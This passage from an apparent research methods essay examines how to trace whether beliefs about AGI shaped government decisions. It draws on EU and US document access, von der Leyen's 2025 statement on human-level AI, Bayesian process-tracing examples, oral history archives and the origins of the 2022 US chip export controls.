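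An example about China has the same problem. Leach writes that senators such as Chris Coons took up the link between AI and American values after industry representatives had laid it out. But Coons made his remarks about the Chinese system at the first hearing, and Rijul Gupta, the executive Leach quotes warning against China's approach, testified at the fifth. Executives from OpenAI and IBM did appear at the first hearing, but the passages Leach quotes from them on this theme are about protecting innovation.

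In another case the order of events does fit. At the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company hoped to build tools that could help with climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems could not do so. At the second, Blumenthal listed both among AI's productive uses and left out the qualification. Altman's testimony is a possible source, though many people were giving the same two examples in 2023.

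Senator Dick Durbin's remarks are a better lead. At the first hearing, he said he had heard that AI could turn a website idea sketched on a napkin into working code. Two months earlier, OpenAI had demonstrated something very similar with GPT-4, using a sketch in a notebook. The detail is specific enough that an interviewer could ask Durbin's staff who put it in his notes. If one of them had watched the demonstration, the senator's exposure came through an employee rather than a witness.

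### How to get documents, and how long it takes

In the European Union, anyone can request documents from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The law gives the Commission 15 working days to respond, and 15 more in exceptional cases. It often takes longer. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, told The Brussels Times (*European Ombudsman at a crossroads*) that 70 percent of her office's inquiries into access requests at the Commission concern delays. That figure covers only the cases she investigates, not all requests.

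A request for documents about the EU's AI Act shows how slow the process can be. The European Ombudsman (2024) reports that a nongovernmental organization made the request while the Act was still a proposal, and that the Commission found 14 documents. It withheld two of them and parts of two others, saying their release could damage international relations. The organization complained in February 2024. The Commission later agreed to wider access "given the passage of time", and the Ombudsman closed the case that November, three months after the Act took effect. The delay would hardly matter to a historian, but the wider access came too late for anyone who wanted to influence the law.

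In the United States, access to government records depends on who holds them. The Freedom of Information Act gives federal agencies 20 working days to respond to a request, though they often take much longer, and lets them withhold classified material and much internal advice. The act does not cover the president's closest advisers or Congress, so researchers can't use it to request Foster's or Lieu's calendar. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, people can request a president's records five years after the president leaves office, but the president can close some kinds, including confidential advice, for up to twelve years. Records from Donald Trump's first term opened to requests in January 2026. Joe Biden's will open in January 2030, though some of the advice he received could stay closed until 2037. Until then, anyone studying the chip export controls will have to rely more on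 interviews and on records from agencies such as the Commerce Department.

Lawsuits can produce documents sooner. Each side can demand relevant records from the other, and those it files as evidence usually become public. Many early OpenAI emails came out this way. But researchers can't plan around lawsuits, and lawyers file the emails that help their case. One side may file an email in which an executive praises an argument about AGI, while neither files the reply explaining that the executive was joking.

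Leaks are often the fastest way to get a document, but they are even more selective. The leaker chooses which memo to release, usually for a reason, and may remove pages that complicate the story. The best check is to ask someone else who received the memo whether the copy is complete. Sometimes a leak is most useful for showing which records exist. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission dealt with a request for public access* describes a request that followed a media report about a chat called the "Washington Group", in which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen exchanged messages with other leaders. The requester sought those messages and asked the Commission to preserve them.

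Documents can also become harder to obtain. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* describes internal rules from December 2024 under which the European Commission presumes that documents from its Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act proceedings are confidential. The two acts are the EU's main laws on large online platforms, so the rules could hide some of the Commission's dealings with companies that also develop AI.

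Interviews can make a request for documents quicker and more precise. An agency may take years to search for "all documents about AGI", but a retired official might remember that a memo on the subject went to the deputy minister in the week of the budget, or might still have a copy at home.

### The basis of von der Leyen's 2025 statement

On May 20, 2025, von der Leyen told the EU's annual budget conference that during talks on the current budget, the EU had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. *President of European Commission expects human level AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records that she then argued the next budget would have to respond fast because nobody could tell where innovation would lead.

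The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for documents showing what the statement was based on, and received an answer about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), an Italian news article, the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature. It named four experts: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

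On November 10, more than 70 scientists published a letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement, and over 200 academics had signed by that Friday. The letter, reprinted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), says that she relied on the three executives and calls their statements marketing. That passage leaves out Bengio, a university professor with no AI company to promote, which makes the Commission's sources look more uniform than they were. *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that the Commission told RTÉ it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, which is a milder claim than the one in the speech.

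The Commission's reply is weak evidence of where the claim in the speech came from, because the Commission wrote it after the speech to answer the request. The reply shows whom the Commission was willing to cite by autumn 2025, which may differ from what the speechwriter had read in May. The ICCL noticed that at least one link in the reply came from ChatGPT, and complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission had not disclosed this. The Commission told RTÉ that its staff use AI in their daily work, always with human oversight (*ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*). The link suggests that somebody asked ChatGPT for supporting sources while preparing the reply, which would make at least that source a later justification. But the speechwriter could also have used ChatGPT in the spring and kept the link.

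An earlier speech helps more with the date. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, delivered in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen had already said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." So nothing published after February can be the original source. Over the next three months, "some expect" became "we expect". Shrishak and Birhane (2025) point out in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the Commission's AI Continent plan, published in April, predicted that the next generation of models would bring a leap toward AGI. The same few officials may have worked on all three texts.

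A researcher could therefore follow up by requesting the drafts and briefing notes for the February speech, and any staff comments on that sentence. An institution asked for the basis of a statement may compose a new answer, so it is better to request records that already exist, such as drafts written between two dates.

The first half of the statement can also be checked. Governments negotiated the current 2021–2027 budget between 2018 and 2020. If Commission staff expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, some paper from those years might say so. If none does, the 2050 date may be a guess about what people used to think, one that also made the change sound more dramatic and strengthened the case for a flexible budget.

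### Did the idea cause the decision?

Even a complete set of drafts would show only how the sentence got into the speech, not whether a belief about AI affected the budget. Jacobs (2013) argues in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas* that a researcher who says an idea caused a decision needs evidence that the decision-makers held the idea, that it shaped their choice, and that it was not simply a product of the material circumstances in which they were choosing. The third condition fails if every official in a ministry would have come to believe in AGI as soon as the money depended on it, because the money then explains the decision without the belief.

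Jacobs gives three reasons why such evidence is hard to get. Politicians have an incentive to give public-spirited reasons for what they do, both at the time and in later interviews. Much of the process takes place in people's heads. And beliefs tend to match interests, partly because people in charge choose subordinates who share their goals. For example, a minister who wants a large chip program will probably appoint someone who already believes in AGI, and that person then has reason to support the program both out of conviction and for the sake of their career.

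Jacobs therefore advises looking well beyond the moment of decision and the few people at the table, and sorts the possible tests by the kind of evidence they use. Applied to the invented defense official's 2023 memo asking for money to secure chips, they could look like this:

- **Communication:** Did she and her colleagues talk about AGI among themselves, or only when asking the treasury for money?
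- **Change over time:** Did the ministry's interest in chips grow when its officials changed their minds about AI, or when tensions over Taiwan rose?
- **Differences between people:** Did another director with the same minister and the same budget pressures, but no belief in AGI, also ask for chips?
- **Diffusion:** Can the researcher trace the idea from an outside source into the ministry, for example through someone who moved there from a think tank?
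- **Substance:** Do the details of the request fit the belief better than they fit the other explanations?

The test of substance is especially useful here because it relies least on anyone's honesty. An official preparing for AGI would want the newest chips for training AI models, in large numbers and before she expected AGI to arrive. An official preparing for a blockade of Taiwan would also want the older, cheaper chips that go into radios and missiles. A reader might therefore learn more from the parts list at the back of the memo than from its opening paragraphs. A mixed list would be harder to interpret, since the official could have worried about both or included the older chips to win over a colleague.

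The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong faced a similar problem. His *Analogies at War* (1992) asked whether American leaders in 1965 really reasoned about Vietnam by comparing it with earlier crises, such as the Korean War and the Munich agreement of 1938, or only used the comparisons to justify what they had already decided. Newly declassified documents and interviews with senior officials let Khong see which analogies came up in private before the decision. He also asked whether an analogy could explain the particular option President Johnson chose.

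China entered the Korean War when American troops advanced toward its border. The fear that it would do the same in Vietnam helps explain why Johnson bombed the North gradually and sent ground troops to the South instead of attacking the North with full force. If he had only wanted an excuse to intervene, he would not have needed a comparison that also gave him a reason for restraint.

Officials often compare AGI to the atomic bomb, and Khong's approach would help to show whether the comparison influenced their decisions or only justified them afterward. If it first appears in speeches after a budget has passed, it is probably a justification. It looks more like a reason for the decision if it appears in early notes and the ministry then chooses a single secret laboratory over grants to universities.

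One complication is that people also try to persuade each other in private, so an official might compare AGI to the atomic bomb in a closed meeting only because the comparison impresses generals. Another is that people can come to believe their own justifications. An official who began citing AGI in 2023 to win money may have believed in it by 2025, much as participants in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments moved toward positions they had been tricked into defending.

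### Hoop tests and smoking guns

How much a document proves depends on how likely it would be to exist under each explanation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favors neither explanation.

Political scientists often describe evidence using four tests that Stephen Van Evera distinguished in 1997, according to TASO's *Process tracing briefing*. The best known are the hoop test and the smoking-gun test. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing does little to confirm it. For example, a product demonstration can only have persuaded an official if she saw it, so a calendar showing her in another country that day would count heavily against that explanation. If the calendar showed that she attended, the demonstration would still be only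 one of several possible explanations.

Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing one weakens it only slightly. An email from that evening saying "I was wrong about AI, and we need to talk about chips tomorrow" would be a smoking gun. Most people who change their minds don't announce it in writing, so the lack of such an email is only weak evidence against the explanation.

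*Process tracing*, the 2015 book that Bennett (2015) edited with Jeffrey Checkel, connects these tests to Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence raises or lowers the probability of an explanation. Some invented numbers show the connection. The last two columns give the likelihood ratio in favor of the explanation:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
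|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 |
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Doubly decisive evidence would show whether an account is true or false, while straw-in-the-wind evidence only slightly changes how likely it is to be true. Most interview statements about influence are straws in the wind or slightly stronger. The four labels are convenient, but evidence doesn't divide neatly into them, so estimating the likelihood ratio directly is often clearer.

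### A worked example

Suppose an official in a trade ministry says a product demonstration in March 2023 convinced him that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. A researcher suspects that an advocacy group had already convinced him. At first, the researcher thinks that one of these explanations is true and that both are equally likely.

If the demonstration persuaded him, he would probably mention it, so the researcher gives his statement a probability of 0.8. If advocates persuaded him, he might still credit the demonstration because it is more memorable and less embarrassing, so the researcher gives his statement a probability of 0.5 in that case. The ratio of 0.8 to 0.5 is 1.6 to 1, which raises the probability that the demonstration persuaded him from 50 to about 62 percent.

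The researcher then finds a memo he wrote in January 2023 that already argues the point. Such a memo would be unlikely if the demonstration persuaded him, though not impossible, since he might have been writing up his director's opinion. The researcher gives it a probability of 0.05. If advocates persuaded him, a memo like this is much more likely to exist, but he might not have written anything down before March, so the researcher gives it 0.4. The memo favors the advocates by 8 to 1. Together the two pieces of evidence give:

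odds that advocates persuaded him = 1 × (0.5 ÷ 0.8) × (0.4 ÷ 0.05) = 5

Odds of 5 to 1 equal a probability of about 83 percent. His statement still counts in favor of the demonstration, but the memo outweighs it.

The 83 percent is only as good as the guesses behind it, so it is worth changing them one at a time:

| Assumption | Chance that advocates persuaded him |
|---|---|
| As above | 83% |
| He would credit the demonstration just as readily either way (0.8 and 0.8) | 89% |
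| He would rarely credit it if advocates had persuaded him (0.8 and 0.2) | 67% |
| Officials in his ministry often argue for things they don't yet believe (memo: 0.2 and 0.4) | 56% |
| Even someone persuaded by advocates would seldom have written so early (memo: 0.05 and 0.1) | 56% |
| The demonstration was three times as likely to begin with | 63% |

The advocates remain the more likely explanation throughout, though sometimes only slightly. The answer depends most on how the researcher interprets the memo, so the researcher should next find out how people in that ministry write memos. A former colleague could say whether the official drafted it himself and whether he believed it.

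A more serious problem is the assumption that there are only two explanations. The official might have worked the argument out from technical papers. Suppose all three explanations start out equally likely, and his statement and the memo are just as likely if he worked the argument out himself as if advocates persuaded him. The probability that advocates persuaded him then falls to about 45 percent, the probability that he relied on his own reading is also about 45 percent, and the probability that the demonstration persuaded him is about 9 percent. The memo is strong evidence against the demonstration, but it doesn't favor advocates over his own reading. To distinguish between those two, the researcher would need something like a phrase in the memo that also appears in the group's briefing.

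The causes could also have worked together. Advocates may have given him the argument in 2022, and the demonstration may later have convinced him it was right. The researcher should treat this combination as a separate explanation and ask what evidence it would have left.

It helps to write down the probabilities before opening the file. Someone who has just found the January memo will easily believe they had expected to find it, for the same reason that people misremember their forecasts.

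### When two witnesses are really one

Suppose the official's deputy also says the demonstration convinced the official. If the deputy went with him and heard him change his mind on the way back to the office, the deputy's statement is useful new evidence. The researcher might estimate the probability that the deputy would say this as 0.6 if the demonstration persuaded the official and 0.2 if advocates did. The chance that advocates persuaded him then falls from 83 to 63 percent.

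But if the deputy only heard the story from him a year later, the deputy would repeat it whether or not it was true. The probability of the deputy repeating it might be 0.9 if the story is true and 0.85 if it is false, because the deputy might have noticed something wrong with a false story. The estimate then moves from 83.3 to 82.5 percent.

Counting repeated stories as independent evidence can reverse the conclusion. If ten colleagues repeated the official's story, and the researcher gave each of them the same weight as the official's own statement, the estimated chance that advocates persuaded the official would fall to about 4 percent. The researcher would be nearly certain that the demonstration had persuaded him, even though every account came from the official himself.

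Press accounts of von der Leyen's statement can also share a source. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the ICCL says she relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, and the scientists' letter says the same. Both claims come from one reply by the Commission, so they are not independent evidence. L'Indipendente describes the same reply but includes Bengio. More articles naming only the three executives would not show that he should be left out, but reading the reply would settle whether it names him.

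Triangulation means checking a claim against different kinds of sources that do not depend on one another. It requires finding out where each source got its information. Questioning several participants together, with the documents in front of them, can show who has been repeating whom. Documents can also repeat one another. If a calendar entry, a trip report and a newsletter all place an official at a demonstration, but his assistant wrote the calendar entry and the other two relied on it, they count as one record of his attendance.

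### When there are no documents

A missing document counts as evidence against an account only if the document would probably exist were the account true, and the researcher would probably find it. TASO borrows an example from Bennett and Checkel in which a person who feels in their pocket for change and finds none can be fairly sure there isn't any. Finding no trace of a private dinner in an archive is much weaker evidence that the dinner didn't happen.

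Suppose the researcher searches for a record that the advocacy group briefed the trade official and finds none. If such briefings usually took place over dinner, there might be only a 10 percent chance that one would leave a record the researcher could find. The failed search would then barely lower the chance that advocates persuaded him, from 83 to 82 percent. If the ministry's rules required a note of every outside meeting, and people followed them, that chance of a findable record might be 90 percent. The same failed search would then lower the estimate from 83 to 33 percent.

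Conversations about AGI and national security are probably closer to the first case. Officials discuss sensitive matters in person or on secure telephones, and outside researchers cannot see the records of classified briefings. People who expect others to request their emails may also write less down. John Dean's private meetings with Nixon are a rare exception only because someone secretly taped them.

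A record can disappear even when everyone agrees that it existed. In January 2024 the French president sent von der Leyen a message on Signal about the EU's trade talks with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. Someone requested the message within days. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, the Commission took 15 months to reply, then said it could not find the message because von der Leyen's phone deleted Signal messages automatically. The Ombudsman criticized the delay but could not establish whether the phone had deleted the message before or after the request arrived.

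The Commission said that its rules did not require anyone to register the message because it had only repeated a known French position. That may well be all the message did, but nobody can check without seeing it. A researcher who found nothing in the files might have wrongly concluded that the French president had not contacted von der Leyen.

EU law makes this mistake easy. When an institution says it does not hold a document, the courts presume this is true unless the person asking has evidence against it. The presumption covers what the institution holds now, not what anyone said or wrote at the time. The courts do expect some explanation, though. The European Commission's *Statement by the Commission on the decision by the General Court* acknowledges that, in another case, the judges found the Commission should have explained in more detail why it did not hold the requested documents.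 Such an explanation can help a researcher estimate how likely a record was to survive. If the Commission says that a phone deleted its messages every week, finding no messages from 2023 is no evidence that none were sent. If it says that staff registered every briefing note and kept them all, a missing note is worth asking about at the next interview.

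## What do oral history archives add to private interviews?

Even when a researcher has checked an official's account against documents, readers usually can't check the interview itself, because the researcher quotes a few sentences and keeps the rest private. An archived oral history gives readers the whole conversation, including the questions, so they can see whether the official or the interviewer first mentioned a think tank. They can also use it for purposes the interviewer didn't foresee. An interview about chips recorded in 2026 might be most useful in 2050 to someone studying how officials dealt with AI companies.

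### How an archive makes an oral history

Projects on the American presidency are a well-developed model for interviewing senior officials. The historian Charles Morrissey started the first one for the Truman Library in the early 1960s, after spending six months reading Truman's papers. Interviewers now usually start while the papers are still closed, so they may work from a briefing book instead. The University of Virginia's Miller Center, which has recorded oral histories of several presidencies, beginning with Jimmy Carter's, prepares such books with a timeline, press reports and the person's own public statements. The person interviewed reads the book too, which helps with dates. Some oral historians object that it can also shape the memories they want to record.

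A team of scholars then asks the questions, so that at least one of them is likely to know about a specialized subject such as arms control. The conversation can last a day or more. The speaker reads the transcript and can correct it or restrict access to parts of it. Under American law, speakers own what they said until they sign it over, and the agreement they sign can set when each part becomes public. The Miller Center did not release its first 30 or so Reagan interviews until 2006, seventeen years after Reagan left office.

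People tend to speak more freely when they know they can edit the transcript later, but readers then see only the edited version. If an official lists five people who taught her about AGI and later deletes one, the deletion may be the most interesting part of the interview. The archive should therefore keep the original recording and mark every cut in the transcript.

### What presidential interviews can recover

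Russell Riley, a political scientist at the Miller Center, compares the White House to a black box. Outsiders can see the speeches and orders that come out of it, but not how the people inside reached them. Riley argues White House papers are less help than historians expect, partly because archivists open them slowly. By one estimate from 2007, the Reagan Library would finish opening its papers in 2100. Officials have also learned from a series of scandals not to write things down. James Baker, secretary of state to the first President Bush, said senior aides knew by then not to take notes at key meetings.

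Interviews can also correct the written record. A former Clinton official told interviewers how a newspaper came to report, wrongly, that she was in line for a seat on a powerful regulatory board. A dinner companion had joked about the idea and alluded to it in a thank-you note, which one of her staff apparently saw and leaked as news. A historian who had only the newspaper would have tried to explain why the appointment fell through.

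Riley's examples are more persuasive about events than about beliefs. The official knew about the joke because she was at the dinner, but people don't learn what changed their minds just by being present. Still, much of the dispute over AGI is about events, such as who briefed whom and when.

Oral histories can also become public sooner than government papers. The Presidential Records Act doesn't cover the Miller Center's transcripts. Researchers can't request Joe Biden's papers until 2030, but a university could publish an interview with one of his advisers next year if the adviser agreed.

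Riley reports that many former White House staff who turn down other researchers will agree to an oral history, and thinks a long embargo can encourage something like a confession. Riley bases this on long experience of interviewing and helping run such projects, not on a comparison. How frank people are also depends on whether they trust the archive. President Lyndon Johnson reportedly liked to read new transcripts from the project on his presidency, and interviewees became less frank once they knew.

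### Critical oral history

The psychologists James Blight and janet Lang and their colleagues wanted to know what leaders had thought and felt during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. They developed critical oral history, which puts former decision-makers, scholars and documents in the same room. The University of Maryland, where the History and Public Policy Program's *Critical Oral History Conference Series* is now based, plans to revive it. A conference works roughly like this:

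1. The organizers choose a crisis and collect newly declassified documents about it. In 1986 Blight found crates of them at the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains records through freedom of information requests.
2. They invite people who made the decisions, if possible from every side, and scholars who have studied the crisis.
3. Everyone works from the same documents.
4. The participants talk for several days without prepared papers. Scholars and former enemies challenge what they say.
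5. Researchers follow up new claims by looking for more documents.

The first conference on the Cuban missile crisis, in 1987, brought together members of President Kennedy's inner circle. Blight and Lang organized five more over the next 15 years, in Moscow, Havana and Antigua, according to UNH Magazine's *Wage Peace, Not War*. It also describes participants who shouted or walked out, and conversations that continued over drinks late into the night.

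The 1989 conference in Moscow helped settle whether Kennedy had traded American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. His administration had always denied it, and *Thirteen Days*, the memoir by his brother Robert, gave few details. Thomas Blanton, the National Security Archive's director, recounts what happened in a 2012 bulletin of the Cold War International History Project. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former Soviet ambassador, said that Robert Kennedy had explicitly offered the trade on October 27, 1962, and cited his own still-secret cables. Theodore Sorensen, a former Kennedy aide, then admitted that he had cut a "very explicit" reference to the deal when he edited the memoir after Robert Kennedy's death.

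Neither memory nor documents alone had settled this. Dobrynin's recollection contradicted a famous book, and Sorensen had kept quiet for twenty years. Dobrynin's cable, made public in 1994, might on its own have reflected a misunderstanding or his wish to impress Moscow. Sorensen's admission explained why the main American account included so little about the trade. Historians still disagree about exactly what Robert Kennedy offered. Blanton notes that some prefer Kennedy's own memo of the meeting to Dobrynin's cable, although someone, possibly Kennedy, crossed out the memo's mention of the trade.

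### Should historians believe the witnesses?

In 1990 Mark Kramer, a specialist on the Soviet bloc, argued in the journal *International Security* that historians were accepting this kind of testimony too readily. According to *What's so Critical About Critical Oral History?* (2024), Kramer applauded the method as innovative but warned that witnesses misremember and try to shape how others see the past. Bruce Allyn, Blight and David Welch defended their work in the same journal. The method partly addresses Kramer's concern, because witnesses speak with documents and other participants in the room, but this helps only if someone there knows enough to recognize an exaggeration.

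The two sides soon had a specific claim to argue about. At the 1992 conference in Havana, the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov mentioned that Soviet forces in Cuba had possessed tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range battlefield weapons. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, thought the interpreter had made a mistake. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, another former Kennedy aide, reported in The New York Review of Books that Soviet troops had been ready to fire these weapons at an American invasion without asking Moscow.

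Kramer replied that Gribkov had shown no documents, and that an agreement to store warheads in Cuba ought to exist if the story were true. Kramer had also listened to the Russian tapes and found that Gribkov had said less than the Americans thought. Schlesinger answered that none of the Cubans at the conference had contradicted Gribkov, and that Allyn had since found a Soviet General Staff assessment in Moscow. Hershberg (1993), in *CWIHP Bulletin No. 3 (Fall 1993)*, published a further exchange between Kramer and Blight, Allyn and Welch. The dispute really involved three claims:

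| Claim | Kramer in 1992 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear weapons were in Cuba | Surprising, and unproven without documents | Soviet records later showed even more of them than Gribkov had described |
| The local commander could use them without asking Moscow | Perhaps planned, but not in force during the crisis | The assessment allowed it only if he could not reach Moscow. Notes of Soviet leadership meetings show Khrushchev forbidding it without direct orders |
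| Crews had already fitted the warheads to the missiles | Gribkov never said so, and put the warheads at least 250 kilometers away | Schlesinger replied only that crews could have fitted them without delay |

Kramer was too skeptical about the weapons, but largely right about the orders. The missing agreement was weak evidence in 1992 because so many Soviet archives were closed. Kramer's best point was that the audience had turned a statement about plans into one about what would have happened. Testimony at these conferences is therefore an excellent guide to which documents to look for, but without those documents it can't support a conclusion about who had authority to do what. Even then, the National Security Archive says the number of weapons and the rules for using them puzzled researchers for years.

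Retellings can also be inaccurate. UNH Magazine reports that the possibility of tactical nuclear weapons had not occurred to the Americans in 1962, but Blanton cites notes showing that the CIA director raised it with Kennedy on October 26.

*What's so Critical About Critical Oral History?* makes a different objection, that Blight and Lang never treated memory itself as a problem. It describes interviews in 2021 with six retired Finnish decision-makers and an American diplomat about peace talks in the 1990s. Each interviewee told the story before reading documents they had written at the time, so the interviewer could see how the documents changed the story. But interviewing people separately did not keep their accounts independent. Finland's former president Tarja Halonen began by repeating what an ambassador, interviewed earlier, had said about the interviewer's Finnish.

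A project on AGI could combine the two designs. Researchers would record the advocates and officials separately, show each of them the documents, and bring them together only at the end. For example, a think tank's director and an official it had briefed could review the drafts of the official's memo together and challenge each other's accounts. Researchers could then check the earlier recordings to see who had changed their story in the joint session.

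### What published interview research leaves out

Most political scientists who interview officials don't archive the results, so readers depend on what they report. Tuncel, in *Elite Interviewing in Political Science*, examined 145 articles that used elite interviews and appeared in 13 leading journals between 2000 and 2023. The number of interviewees ranged from two to 513 in the articles that gave one. Many articles left out basic information, even from their online appendices:

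| Information | Articles that left it out |
|---|---|
| The number of people interviewed | 26% |
| Whether the interviews followed a fixed set of questions | About 60% |
| How the researchers recruited people | 71% |
| A list of interviewees, even by role | 82% |
| Why they did or did not name people | 88% |
| The questions | 90% |

Researchers may have done something well and still left it out of their article. Tuncel also excluded books, which have more room for such details. But if an article says officials credited an AI safety group with changing their minds, a reader who lacks these details can't tell whether the officials were four people whom the group recommended and whose interviewers named the group in the question.

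Reporting has improved in recent years, and articles with an appendix about the interviews were more likely to explain their decisions about anonymity and consent. Appendices may encourage openness, or careful researchers may be more likely to write them. Tuncel proposes that every interview study report at least how many people it interviewed, how it chose them, what form the interviews took, how people gave consent, and how it protected their identities. Studies of where beliefs came from could usefully add the exact questions and a note of who first mentioned each source.

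### Anonymity or attribution?

About 70 percent of the articles in Tuncel's review hid the names of everyone interviewed, 23 percent gave names, and the rest named only some interviewees. Anonymity makes sense when naming an AI safety group could damage a career, but it prevents anyone else from comparing the account with the speaker's calendar, emails or earlier statements.

Anonymity may also protect people less than they expect. "A former White House official who worked on AI in 2023" could describe only a few dozen people, and their colleagues would probably recognize the stories, while the outsiders trying to check the account would not. A vaguer description hides the person better but can mislead readers. In 2003 Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff, got a reporter to agree to call him a "former Hill staffer", which was true but concealed his real interest in the story.

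Some people don't want anonymity. Jukka Valtasaari, one of the retired Finnish diplomats, asked why he would want to be anonymous. Researchers should therefore ask each person whether they want anonymity rather than promise it to everyone.

An embargo is often the best compromise. The speaker gives a full account under their own name, the archive closes the risky passages until an agreed date, and later researchers can check everything. The main drawback is the delay, which matters if governments are making decisions about AGI now. In the meantime, an archive could let a second researcher read the closed transcript in confidence, compare it with the available documents and publish only whether they conflict.

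### What exists on AI policy

Existing collections cover senior officials or AI, but seldom both. The presidential oral histories from Carter to Clinton concern governments that left office before AGI became a policy issue. Columbia University's oral history of Barack Obama's presidency is more promising, because Obama discussed general AI with *Wired* in 2016. In Britain, the Institute for Government publishes public transcripts of interviews with former ministers in its *Ministers Reflect* series. The standard questions are about how to do the job, so AGI would come up only if a minister had dealt with it.

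The Computer History Museum in California and the Charles Babbage Institute at the University of Minnesota hold hundreds of interviews on the history of computing, many of them open online. In 1989 the institute interviewed the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky for a project on the Pentagon agency that had funded their research. The project also interviewed officials who had given out the money, so readers can compare their accounts with the researchers'. A collection on AGI policy would also need interviews with both researchers and officials.

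An interview with Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, comes closer to the subject. Ball left the White House in August 2025 and within weeks gave an 85-minute exit interview to Statecraft, a newsletter and podcast about how government works. The transcript, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, is public. The host, Santi Ruiz, never asks where Ball's views on advanced AI came from, and the term AGI doesn't come up.

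The interview can still help researchers decide where to look. Ball said that most of the research behind the plan predated his job at the White House, and that by late April the draft was about 75 percent the same as the version published in July. Most of the next two and a half months went to working with government agencies. If so, researchers should look for the plan's sources mainly in what Ball read and wrote before joining, and less in the agencies' comments. Ball also said that some of the public's 10,000 responses were extremely useful, especially on power for data centers. Michael Kratsios, Ball's boss, had traced the plan to President Trump's first term. Both accounts could be true, and each puts its speaker near the center. Ball admitted emphasizing the parts of the work he felt he was good at.

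Ruiz asked who had advised Ball to visit the agencies in person. Ball declined to say, because the conversation was private and the person hadn't given permission. This advice had nothing to do with AGI, but an official might have the same reason not to name the person who convinced her about AGI. An oral historian could have recorded the name and sealed that passage for ten years.

### A program for AGI policy

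A university could start with about 40 interviews, a number similar to some of the Miller Center's projects. It should first interview people who have left government and whose memories are fading, such as Biden's AI advisers and the congressional staff who prepared the 2023 hearings. It should also interview the advocates who briefed them, and officials who heard the same arguments and rejected them. Serving officials may be unable to say much, but they could deposit a short, sealed statement each year on what they expect from AI and whom they have learned from, if their employer's rules allow it.

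Transcripts should be open unless there is a specific reason to close a passage, such as that it names a private adviser or a colleague who is still in office. The archive should immediately publish a list of all its interviews, with the date, main topics and speaker's employer at the time, so that researchers know what they will eventually be able to read.

The archive must not promise more secrecy than it can deliver. Boston College told former members of Northern Irish paramilitary groups that their interviews would stay closed until they died. In 2011 American prosecutors subpoenaed some of the recordings at Britain's request, and the courts made the college hand over part of them. Lawsuits and congressional investigations are common enough in AI that the archive should tell interviewees about this risk before they start.

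An embargo also doesn't make it legal to record classified information. University interviewers should keep to unclassified subjects and let speakers submit the transcript for government review where their secrecy agreements require it. If a speaker says "I can't discuss that briefing", the transcript should include the refusal so that later researchers know there may be a gap. Government historians can record classified interviews, and the National Security Agency's historians have released some of theirs years later. Government historians should ask who was kept out of the meetings as well as who attended. Ball told Statecraft that officials sometimes classify a discussion to limit who can take part, so secrecy doesn't always mean that intelligence was behind a decision.

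Former officials who now work for AI companies are harder to interview. They may own shares, want government contracts for their employer or have signed agreements restricting what they can say. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. The archive should ask about such agreements and financial interests, and publish the answers with the transcript. Speakers may need a lawyer's advice, but their employer should have no right to edit an interview about their time in government. Better still, the archive could record people as soon as they leave government, before they have a new employer to protect.

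## What do officials say lay behind the US chip export controls?

Several people who would belong in such an archive have already talked to journalists and researchers about the October 2022 chip export controls. The controls largely stopped American companies, and many foreign ones, from selling China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. They are the leading candidate for a case where the strategic view of AGI changed a major government's policy.

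### From the first plan to the rule

The idea came partly from outside the government. During Trump's first term, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published papers on controlling China's access to chips. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on conversations with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that several CSET staff then joined the Biden administration, including Jason Matheny, its founding director, and the researchers Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan. Chris McGuire joined from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created. Several former officials described Chhabra, who worked under the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, as a key architect of the controls.

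The order of events rules out some causes:

- In 2019 and 2020, Trump's first administration restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML, a Dutch company, from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. It also began using the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington restrict foreign goods if American technology went into making them.
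- In early 2021, Biden's new staff started planning controls on chipmaking equipment. They had instructions to do so from the transition, before Biden took office.
- In summer 2021, the heads of the national security agencies approved an internal technology strategy paper. The staff had a first plan for the controls by late 2021, and Biden had signed off by early 2022.
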